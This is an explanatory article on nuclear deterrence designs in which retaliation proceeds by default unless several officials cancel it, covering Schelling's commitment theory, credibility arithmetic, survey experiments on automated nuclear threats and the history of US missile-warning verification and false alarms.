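# Retaliation by default with a multi-party human override

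## What the design is and how it differs from ordinary nuclear command

Retaliation by default with a multi-party human override is a type of threat in which a state commits in advance to strike back if it suffers a certain kind of attack. Once people have confirmed that the attack happened, the retaliation goes ahead without any further order unless several people act together to cancel it. No publicly known nuclear system has all of these features, though some have one or two. Partly similar arrangements exist in sanctions law and cyber operations.

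Suppose a country with a small nuclear arsenal falls into a crisis with a stronger neighbour. On Monday its president arms the commitment to answer a nuclear strike on the capital with a nuclear reply. On Thursday, at 2:00 in the afternoon, sensors report an explosion over the capital. Duty officials in two bunkers compare the readings, and at 2:25 they confirm a nuclear attack by the neighbour. Their confirmation starts a 60-minute countdown to launch. Any two of the president, the defence minister and the head of the armed forces can cancel the launch before 3:25. But the president is dead, and the minister is in a car with no working telephone. The general thinks a reply would be pointless and cancels, but no second person does, so the missiles launch at 3:25.

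The rule in that story is *default retaliation*, which means that once its conditions hold, retaliation goes ahead unless someone cancels it. Cancelling it is an *override*, and the hour in which an override can still stop retaliation is the *override window*. The *override rule* requires two of three people to agree, or k of n in general, where k is the number who must agree and n is the number entitled to take part. The officials' check is *verification*, which includes *attribution*, or determining who carried out the attack. *Silence* means that a person makes no decision, whether because they are dead, cut off, undecided or out of time.

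If the officials in the bunkers had never confirmed the attack, the clock would not have started and nothing would have launched. Once they had confirmed it, silence from the president and the minister favoured launching. The threat of retaliation therefore survives the loss of the country's leaders but not the loss of the officials who confirm an attack, so an attacker who destroyed the bunkers first would face no default retaliation.

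### Deterrence and the fear of losing the leaders

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making an attack look worse than holding back. *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* (Dumbacher) explains that US policy does this by promising to answer a nuclear attack on the United States with nuclear weapons. Keeping that promise requires a *second-strike* capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes mutually assured destruction as the condition in which each side recognises that both have this ability. It cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that the balance is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate by striking first.

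Weapons that survive an attack are no use as a threat if nobody expects their owner to fire them. *Credibility* is how likely the other side thinks it is that a state will carry out its threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain why nuclear threats are often hard to believe, focusing mainly on threats to use nuclear weapons first. If the target could still launch a devastating counterstrike, a rational leader would hold back, and the target can work that out. Threats to retaliate raise a related doubt. After the capital has been destroyed, firing back saves nobody in it and may bring a second salvo down on the remaining cities.

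An attacker can also attempt *decapitation*, which means killing or cutting off the leaders who could order retaliation. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers describe how American planning was shaped by the fear that a surprise attack might kill the president before anyone could begin to manage a war, or leave the arsenal useless by breaking the link to the forces. One remedy was *pre-delegation*, in which the president gives subordinates authority in advance to use force in stated circumstances. Under pre-delegation, a subordinate must still decide to use that authority, whereas default retaliation requires no further approval once the attack is confirmed. Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that delegating nuclear use to lower-level commanders early in a crisis endangers stability. Arming a default on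 the first day of a crisis creates a similar danger.

Both remedies run into the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never work otherwise. Horowitz and colleagues quote Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, who judged that meeting both demands is effectively "impossible". For example, Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with pre-delegated authority must hold everything needed to issue a valid order without help from above. That commander could therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, unusually strict civilian control, and some measures that serve it make the first two harder to reconcile.

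The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* ties both "always" and "never" to the credibility of deterrence, so "never" is more than a safety requirement. A state cannot credibly threaten with weapons that may not work, and an adversary has little reason to respect a red line if the weapons might go off even when nobody has crossed it. A retaliatory system can therefore make two kinds of error. *Failed retaliation* is the absence of a promised response to a real attack. *Wrongful retaliation* is a response to an attack that did not happen, or a response against the wrong party. Retaliation by default makes failed retaliation less likely but wrongful retaliation more likely, and verification and the override are there to reduce that added risk.

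### How an American launch order works

Ordinary American nuclear command follows an *authorisation rule*, under which nuclear weapons are used only if enough entitled people order it. In the United States, the president alone is enough. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers may refuse an illegal order, though the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

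Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the steps for an incoming missile attack:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Warning teams in Colorado and Nebraska give their commanders a first estimate of how confident they are that an attack is under way. Ground radars can pick up intercontinental missiles about ten minutes after launch.
2. An emergency conference brings in more and more senior officials and, if the threat looks serious enough, the president.
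3. When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon's command centre convenes a separate, formal decision conference. The president can pick a prepared plan or ask for a new one.
4. The president proves his identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and can send it within a minute.
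5. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes, and then prepare to fire.

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast takes perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes of this time to decide. Knight-Boyle notes that the president may also wait for the attack to land before choosing a response. If no order comes from the president or a lawful successor, the crews have nothing to authenticate and the missiles stay in their silos.

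American practice calls for several people to act together to launch nuclear weapons. A submarine launch reportedly takes four, and land-based missiles depend on a voting system among two-officer crews. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) lists "requiring more than one party to commit the force" among the safeguards that nuclear states have developed. A multi-party override reverses this by requiring several people to hold the force back.

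Under "decide under attack", a reform idea Dumbacher describes, the president would learn of an attack, choose to retaliate, and tell the military to wait until a set hour before carrying out the order. This delay would be somewhat like an override window, but a living president would still have to give the order, so the idea does little to address the risk of decapitation. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because it would create problems for deterrence and for assuring allies.

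### Four arrangements compared

The table compares the authorisation rule with two forms of default retaliation and with *full automation*, where a machine, once someone has switched it on, detects an attack and retaliates with no human decision.

| Arrangement | What brings retaliation about | What stops it | What silence leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation rule | Enough entitled people order it | Nobody has to do anything | No retaliation |
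| Default retaliation that one person can stop | Officials confirm the attack and the override window runs out | Any one entitled person cancels in time | Retaliation, if officials have confirmed the attack |
| Default retaliation that several people must stop together | Officials confirm the attack and the override window runs out | At least k of the n entitled people cancel in time | Retaliation, if officials have confirmed the attack, even when fewer than k people have cancelled |
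| Full automation | The machine registers an attack | Nothing, once the machine has registered an attack | Retaliation, whether or not the attack is real |

A president may have good information and ten minutes to respond, but still be unable to decide what to do. The country then does not retaliate under an authorisation rule, but does under either form of default. The weapons and evidence are the same in both cases, which differ only in what happens if the president never reaches a decision.

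The two middle rows give different results when one person wants to stop and the others are silent or disagree. If any one person can cancel, a single clear-headed official can prevent a catastrophe, but an enemy needs to frighten, bribe or impersonate only one official to make the threat worthless. Requiring several people to cancel prevents that attack, but it also means the lone clear-headed official (the general in the example) can't stop the retaliation. Choosing k and n is a problem in probability, and the answer depends heavily on how many of the n people are likely to survive and stay in contact.

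*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) observes that automated launch systems "do not completely eliminate human choice". Even under full automation, the last row of the table, someone has to write the trigger conditions and turn the system on. But people make all of these choices before the attack, when nobody yet knows what the evidence will look like.

The weapons also have to survive until the override window closes. A state whose missiles would be destroyed within 30 minutes cannot give its officials an hour to cancel. The United States probably could, since some of its submarine-based missiles might survive an attack, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching while an attack is still in progress. Yet Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to states that fear losing their ability to retaliate after a first strike. If they are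 right, the states with the strongest motive to adopt retaliation by default are also the least able to allow a long override window.

### People in the loop and people on the loop

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the usual definitions for classifying automated weapons by the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, the machine does part of a job, then waits for human input before it continues. With a human *on the loop*, the machine can do the whole job by itself while a person watches and can step in. With humans *out of the loop*, nobody can step in. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a human in the loop. It can select targets by itself, but it engages them only after a person presses a "Confirm" button, according to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*.

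Default retaliation with an override combines human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control. People are in the loop for the finding that an attack has happened, because the clock cannot start without their approval. They are on the loop for the response, which goes ahead without approval unless they stop it. They can stop it only as a group. The general in the example could not stop anything alone and so was, for practical purposes, out of the loop.

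Scharre and Horowitz warn that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, goes further and argues that the US military should drop the loop vocabulary, partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. A government could likewise accurately describe default retaliation as having a human in the loop, since no missile is launched until an official confirms an attack. A critic could reply, just as accurately, that no human ever orders the launch.

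Official rules already use this vocabulary. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, forbids US agencies to use AI with the aim of removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Dumbacher reads US policy, and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, as ensuring that only humans can decide to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether retaliation by default would comply. A countdown timer is not AI, and a president who arms the commitment has in some sense made a decision. But the president makes that decision days or months early, about a hypothetical attack, and the quoted wording does not settle whether that counts.

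A human approval is also only as reliable as the information behind it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions what human control amounts to when decision-makers rely on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to do otherwise. When retaliation is the default, this concern applies mainly to the officials who verify, because theirs is the last approval required.

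### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

A train driver's dead man's switch is a handle or pedal that the driver must keep holding. If the driver faints and lets go, the power cuts out and the emergency brake comes on. Silence stops the machine, and a stopped train is nearly always safer than one with nobody in control. Engineers call such a device *fail-safe*. (The Nuclear Threat Initiative's "fail-safe reviews" are something broader, periodic independent checks on how well nuclear systems resist accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.)

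A *fail-deadly* device uses the same principle to do harm. The US Strategic Air Command fitted nuclear bombers with a switch that the crew could arm. Once armed, it would detonate the bombs if the aircraft dropped below a set height, as it would after being shot down. Default retaliation is fail-safe until officials confirm the attack and fail-deadly from then on.

The railway version is also known to fail when an incapacitated driver's body keeps the pedal down. This happened in 2003 near Waterfall, Australia, where a driver died of a heart attack at the controls and the brake never came on. Many modern trains therefore sound a bell every minute or so and brake unless the driver responds. A switch of this kind detects whether a signal is present, but not why. In default retaliation the signal is a cancellation, so the system responds the same way whether the president wants to launch or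 is trying to cancel and can't get through.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter, the best-known fail-deadly nuclear system, did not retaliate by default. According to Horowitz and colleagues, if the military leadership went silent, launch authority passed to duty officers in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

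## Why a default makes a threat more believable

An attacker who knew about Perimeter could still have hoped that the duty officers in the bunker would refuse to launch. An attacker can hope for this whenever somebody has to choose to retaliate, because by then retaliating may do the victim no good. Default retaliation leaves the choice only to the people who can override it. How much more believable this makes the threat depends mostly on how hard the override is to use.

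### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) distinguishes threats from warnings. Someone who tells a trespasser that they will call the police is giving a warning, since they would want to do so anyway. Saying they will shoot the trespasser is a threat, because they would clearly prefer not to when the moment came. Someone who makes such a threat has no reason to carry it out before or after the event. They do have a reason to bind themselves in advance, because if the threat works they will never have to carry it out.

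Nuclear retaliation can have the same structure. Suppose a country has lost its capital and would lose five of its ten remaining cities if it fired back. An attacker who expects the surviving leaders to hold back for that reason has little to fear. Those leaders would have been safer the day before the attack if they had made themselves unable to call off retaliation.

Real leaders may be too angry to reason like this. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a later book, treats threats to defend the homeland as believable almost without effort. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had first recalculated whether it was the right policy. The threats that are hard to make believable are mostly those made on behalf of other countries. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, likewise accept that nuclear weapons seem to deter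 major nuclear attacks on a country's own territory, and say that scholars disagree about everything beyond that. A default therefore adds little believability when the attack is huge and an angry government survives it, but more when the attack is limited or kills the people whose anger made the threat believable.

### Ways of giving up the choice

Schelling explains commitment with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just says he won't go higher, a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer won't believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 including the forfeit, and the seller can see that he would rather walk away.

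The seller can still find the third person and pay them a little to release the buyer. Schelling's answer is for the buyer to bet with several people, because bringing them all into the negotiation may cost too much. A multi-party override applies the same idea to retaliation, since an attacker would have to win over several officials.

Armies have long burned the bridges behind them so that the enemy can see they have no retreat. The Western garrison in Cold War Berlin, which included about 7,000 Americans, had a similar purpose. It could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling writes that its soldiers could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. Strategists call such a force a *tripwire*. It leaves the president free to do nothing, but makes doing nothing so humiliating that the other side cannot count on it. An override that is possible but painful to use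 works the same way.

Schwartz and Horowitz compare nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car leaves the other as the only person who can prevent a crash. Lawyers call this the *last clear chance*, and Schelling advises leaving it to the adversary. But a driver without a steering wheel goes straight on whatever the other driver does, whereas default retaliation should follow only an attack, so it has to leave the adversary a safe alternative. Schelling argues that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy an adversary who complies. Default retaliation with an override also gives up less control than the driver does, because a few people on the victim's side can still call off the retaliation.

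A government can also hand the decision to someone less reluctant. In the 1960s some strategists proposed giving nuclear weapons directly to German troops, reasoning that they would hesitate less than Americans to use them in a war on German soil and that Soviet leaders would recognise this. Proposals for pre-delegation to American commanders had a similar motive, which Schelling describes as replacing "civilian hesitancy" with "military boldness". But even a bold commander must still choose to launch, and Schwartz and Horowitz base their case for the credibility of automation on this point. Public pledges and forces on high alert also leave that choice to a person, while a computer does not take into account that launching would be suicidal unless someone has programmed it to.

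Two military orders come closer to default retaliation than any of these devices. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to assume that any order to stop was false. A Swiss order of April 1940, which every soldier carried in his service book, declared that Switzerland would fight if attacked and that any word to the contrary was enemy propaganda. Both made resistance the default and ruled out an override by treating any cancellation as false. Schelling thinks they were meant mainly for discipline and morale, but adds that such arrangements could strengthen deterrence and also be quite dangerous. A Norwegian government that had agreed to a ceasefire would have struggled to convince its own officers that the order to stop was real.

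### How likely retaliation has to be

An attacker may hold back without being sure of retaliation. Let G be what it gains if nobody retaliates, and L what it loses on balance if somebody does, both measured against leaving things as they are. If the chance of retaliation is p, attacking brings (1 − p)G − pL on average. The attacker does better to hold back when this is negative, which happens when

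p > G / (G + L).

Schelling derives the same condition with the gain set to 1. Suppose that seizing a province is worth 10 to the attacker, and that nuclear retaliation would leave it 190 worse off than if it had not attacked. Any perceived chance of retaliation above 5% is then enough to deter it. If retaliation would leave it only 10 worse off, the chance has to exceed 50%. A nuclear threat can therefore work even when the attacker thinks it is probably a bluff. In the first case, a default that raised the perceived chance from 3% to 6% would be enough to deter the attack.

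The calculation assumes that the attacker finds the current situation tolerable. A leader who expects to be attacked first, or to lose power, also gains by avoiding that outcome. This makes G larger, so deterring the attack requires a higher chance of retaliation.

Wrongful retaliation matters here too. Let r be the chance that the other state retaliates even though no attack has taken place, and suppose that retaliation does the same damage, G + L, in both cases. Attacking then brings G − p(G + L) on average, and holding back brings −r(G + L). Holding back is better only when

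p − r > G / (G + L).

So each percentage point of false-alarm risk cancels a percentage point of credibility. In the province example, a state that would retaliate 8% of the time after a real attack, but also 4% of the time without one, would not deter the attacker, because the difference is four points and the attacker's threshold is five.

Accidents hurt the state making the threat as well, and Schelling works out how far. He gives that state a value of 1 if deterrence works, 0 if the other side gets its way, and −Y if the threat has to be carried out. He then supposes that the risk of an accident rises in step with the threat, so that a threat with probability p of being carried out goes off by accident with probability αp. On these assumptions the threat is worth making only if

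p < 1 / (α(1 + Y)).

Suppose that Y is 99 and α is 0.1, so a threat certain to be carried out would go off by accident one time in ten. The ceiling is then 10% and the province's floor is 5%, so only threats between the two are useful. Schelling's best choice is barely above the floor, because a more certain threat adds accidents without adding deterrence. If α is 0.3, the ceiling drops to about 3%, which is below the floor, and no threat is worth making.

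On this reasoning, a state shouldn't want retaliation to be as automatic as possible. Verification and an override are useful if they lower α, which they do if they prevent a larger share of wrongful than of rightful retaliation.

### What an override has to cost

The second condition concerns the victim after the attack. Let B be the benefit of backing down, such as the cities that a second enemy salvo would otherwise destroy, and C the cost of using the override. The default survives the victim's second thoughts when

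C > B.

Schelling's games with penalties follow this rule. In one, a player gains 2 by breaking a commitment, so only a penalty above 2 makes the commitment believable. With a smaller penalty, the adversary knows the player will break the commitment, and the penalty is simply a loss. In another game, one player needs a penalty above 3 and the other above 4. If 3.5 is the only size available, the first player can make a believable threat, but the second loses because he cannot arrange a large enough penalty for himself.

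An attacker will rarely know B exactly, so a costly override partly commits the victim to retaliate. Suppose the attacker thinks B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the override costs nothing, the victim will almost always use it. If it costs 30, there is a 30% chance that B is below the cost and the default stands. If it costs 100 or more, the victim is fully committed. In the province example, a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attacker, so the override would only need to cost slightly more than 5.

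That example makes the design look more effective than it may be, because the benefit of backing down after a nuclear attack may be enormous. If B is never below 60, a penalty of 30 for overriding the default won't change the decision. The people deciding are unlikely to give disgrace, prosecution or a ruined career more weight than the survival of several cities. A multi-party override is more likely to keep the default in place because an official who is willing to accept the personal penalty still needs others to join in.

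The same burden, C, also makes it harder to stop a mistake. Suppose that cancelling is worth 60 after a real attack and 1,000 after a false alarm, when it prevents a nuclear war. Officials who put the chance of a false alarm at q will cancel if 60(1 − q) + 1,000q is greater than C. If C is 100, they cancel when q is above about 4%, but if C is 500, q must be above about 47%. A higher C makes the threat more believable after a real attack, but it also means that officials with serious doubts may let a wrongful retaliation go ahead.

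### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's best-known answer to the commitment problem is "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side creates a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. He gives the example of a small box containing a roulette wheel. Its owner sets it running, proves to the Russians that he cannot stop it, and tells them that each day it has a fixed chance of setting off total war until they meet his demands. He does not have to convince them that he would choose war. Schelling adds that such a device may be safer the more automatic it is, because the adversary then has less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve.

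He argues that uncertainty about events outside anyone's control frightens an adversary more than uncertainty about what a government will choose. A government that says it might retaliate, depending on how its leaders feel at the time, is close to admitting a bluff, because the adversary can guess that they will prefer not to. Governments produce plenty of uncontrolled uncertainty in a crisis, when a decision may depend on who happens to be in the room or which study somebody has finished.

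Under default retaliation with a multi-party override, an attacker may be convinced that the president, the defence minister and the head of the armed forces would all want to cancel the retaliation, but it cannot be sure that two of them will be alive and able to communicate within the hour. The threat can therefore stay believable even if everyone knows that the leaders do not want to carry it out.

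The design also changes what an attacker wants to destroy. Killing the leaders may prevent retaliation that needs their authorisation, but under a default, once officials have confirmed an attack, it removes the people who could have stopped the launch. An attacker counting on a cancellation would have to spare the leaders and their telephone lines, which makes decapitation less attractive. The attacker would not have the same reason to spare the officials who confirm the attack.

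### What the other side has to know and believe

A default doesn't deter an attacker who hasn't heard of it, which was a problem for the Soviet Union as long as it kept Perimeter secret. The attacker also has to hear of it in time. Schelling points out that an adversary may already have made an irreversible move when the message arrives, or may cut communications to avoid receiving it. In either case, announcing the default only makes disaster more likely.

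An adversary must also believe the claim, and words alone are weak evidence. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling suspects that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could support its claim with a test or demonstration, or with public and private statements that would be damaging to go back on. A test can show that a system works, but not that it is switched on or that the president has no secret way to turn it off.

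If an override is declared, the attacker knows that retaliation can be called off. Schelling thought it would be hard to keep the Soviet Union from expecting the United States to reconsider and give it what his children called "one more chance". He also advised leaving as little room as possible for discretion, because both sides will want to use it once deterrence has failed. In one of his examples, the West had committed clearly to defending West Berlin but only vaguely to the city as a whole, and it interpreted the vague commitment leniently when the Berlin Wall went up. Verification leaves similar room for discretion, because officials who dread retaliation can decide that the evidence is inconclusive.

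An attacker could also use the override window to bargain. It might strike one target and then promise to stop if the victim cancelled the retaliation. Both sides would gain from such a deal. Schelling describes this stage, after a threat has failed, when both sides want to undo it but may disagree about how. A longer window gives officials more time to discover a false alarm but also gives the attacker more time to make offers. The attacker would have to persuade as many people as the override rule requires to cancel.

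Both sides may also commit themselves at the same time. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where each offer binds its sender when signed but reaches the other side later. If both sign incompatible offers, neither can withdraw and the sale fails. Two retaliatory defaults are compatible as long as nobody attacks, because each side waits for the other to strike first. They become dangerous if one state commits itself to crossing a line and the other commits itself to punishing that. A false alarm is even worse, because one state's mistaken retaliation is a real attack on the other, whose officials would be right to confirm it and start their own countdown.

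### Three experiments on automated threats

No country has openly used an automated launch system to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested such a threat with survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They asked participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

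The researchers then varied whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision to launch. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected the forbidden action. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and the risk that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether they would support crossing the line.

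| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 |
| Comparison | Different people read each version | Different people read each version | Each MP read both, in random order |
| Wording on who had the final say | Included | Removed | Removed |
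| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | About 12 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Perceived risk of accidental use | About 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |

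In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about Putin deciding. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people see Russia as more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because either kind of nuclear threat had already pushed opinion close to its limit.

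Respondents thought automation made a launch about 12 points more likely if NATO crossed the line and about 13 points more likely if it didn't, so the changes in credibility and accident risk nearly cancel out. By the p − r condition, that gives respondents no extra reason to respect the line, yet more of them wanted to. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself encourage a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and Russia then turns the system off, but the danger of an accident remains if the system stays on.

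Automation made the MPs more cautious without making them think a launch was more likely. The fall in support was equivalent to about ten of the 117 MPs, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if automation had no effect. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine that nobody can bargain with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented automated threat. Neither explanation requires the threat to be more credible in the usual sense, so the MP results support the commitment argument less directly than the results from the public do.

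An earlier draft of *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) also gives results for a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague threat, 38.5% after the explicit threat with Putin deciding, and 39.1% after the automated one. Stating the nuclear threat openly raised their estimates more than automating it did.

The scenario in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments also differs from the retaliation that a default would usually protect. In the experiments, a state has just invaded its neighbour and is threatening to use nuclear weapons first. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as fundamentally defensive, and the same is true of proposals for an American automated system. A threat to answer a nuclear strike on one's own capital is more believable from the start, so automation can add less to its credibility. The intelligence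 reports in the scenario also removed most of the doubt about whether the system was real and active, whereas a government announcing a default would have to overcome that doubt by itself.

No version of the threat described a multi-party override. The first study ruled out any override with a sentence giving the computer the final say. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the second study because a real system might well include some kind of override. Automation still made the threat more credible to the public, but participants weren't told whether an override existed, and many may have assumed that nobody could stop the machine. Researchers could test the effect of an override directly by telling one group that a single official could cancel the launch, another that several officials would have to agree to cancel it, and a third that nobody could cancel it.

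## How people check that an attack has happened

Each percentage point of false-alarm risk cancels a point of credibility, so a default is worth little unless the officials who start the countdown can tell a real attack from a false alarm. More is public about American missile warning than about any other country's. American officers compare two kinds of sensor, confer on a series of calls, and draw on what they know about the state of the world. They have dismissed every false alarm that has become public, in one case only as the predicted time of impact was passing.

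### From the satellite to the conference call

Infrared satellites give the first warning of a missile launch, and ground radars give the second. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

American practice normally requires both kinds of sensor to agree, a rule that officers call *dual phenomenology*. Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so something that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* recounts how a radar in Greenland picked up what looked like dozens of Soviet missiles in October 1960, but was actually the moon rising over Norway. An infrared satellite watching at the time would have detected no hot exhaust.

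The rule has had exceptions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) mentions one for early and substantial evidence from a single source. Missiles from submarines near the coast could destroy many of the radars within minutes, so without an exception, an attacker could prevent confirmation by hitting the radars first.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how missile warnings are checked, using a 2011 document that US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, released in redacted form. Operators pick out a possible missile from background noise such as solar glare or the northern lights. They then work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and pass the result to the command centres. Strategic Command accepts that false reports "can never be eliminated", since a less sensitive system would miss some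 real launches. Commanders tolerate more false reports of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, in return for faster warnings. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release one of these short-range warnings, but a site commander may drop the second action in a crisis, when a false report could do the most harm.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of conference call. Duty officers hold a *missile display conference* to look at the data. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, sees a possible threat, a *threat assessment conference* brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A *missile attack conference* adds the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display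 conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

NORAD's commander gives the president and the Canadian prime minister the official judgement on whether North America is under attack, as DeGering (2016) explains in *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?* Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep that job separate from responding, because the two require different judgements under extreme pressure. Default retaliation partly merges them, because the officials who confirm an attack know that they are also starting the countdown.

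Operators tell the conference how confident they are, but a confident report can still mislead. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, Odom, a White House military aide, joined a threat assessment call, which he described to his superior in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). One of three West Coast radars indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. The duty officer considered bringing in the defence secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object turned out to be part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The radar had detected a real object, but NORAD's confidence in the system did not establish that the object was a missile.

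### How much an alarm proves

When real attacks are rare, even very accurate sensors produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that real attacks come once in 1,000 years, serious false alarms come once in five years, and the sensors catch 99% of attacks. In 10,000 years there would be 10 real attacks, of which the sensors would catch 9.9 on average, and 2,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm meant a real attack would be

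9.9 / (9.9 + 2,000) ≈ 0.5%.

Suppose a second sensor also catches 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, independently of the first. About 9.8 real attacks and 20 false alarms would get through both sensors. A confirmed alarm would then be real much more often than with one sensor, but still only about 33% of the time. For officials to be 99% sure that a confirmed alarm was real, the second sensor would have to wrongly confirm only about one false alarm in 20,000.

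The improvement also depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. A fault in a computer that handles data from both could cause a false alarm in which both appear to show an attack.

| Evidence | Real attacks confirmed in 10,000 years | False alarms confirmed in 10,000 years | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.9 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Two independent sensors | 9.8 | 20 | 33% |
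| Two sensors, with 1% of false alarms caused by a shared fault | 9.8 | 40 | 20% |
| Two sensors, with 10% of false alarms caused by a shared fault | 9.8 | 218 | 4% |

If one false alarm in ten comes from a shared fault, most of the benefit of the second sensor disappears.

Nobody knows the true rate of real attacks, because no country with a missile-warning system has suffered a nuclear attack. The rate also changes with events. Suppose officials have good reason to think there is a 1% chance of an attack this week. On the figures above, a week would bring only about 0.004 serious false alarms, so an alarm from a single sensor would be right about 72% of the time. The improvement comes entirely from what the officials know about the crisis, since the sensor is no better than before. If they have misread the crisis, they may be 72% confident in an alarm that has only a 0.5% chance of being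 real.

### Four false alarms

| Date | What the warning showed | Cause | Time taken to dismiss it | How officers caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A huge Soviet attack | Simulated attack data reached NORAD's live screens | Three to eight minutes, depending on the account | The sensors showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A 46-cent chip failed in NORAD's communications equipment | Minutes | Data straight from the sensors showed nothing, and the numbers made no sense |
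| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds confused a Soviet satellite system | Minutes to report a malfunction, and over 20 minutes to be sure | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would be so small |
| 25 January 1995 | A possible American submarine missile | A Norwegian research rocket | Under ten minutes by most accounts | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

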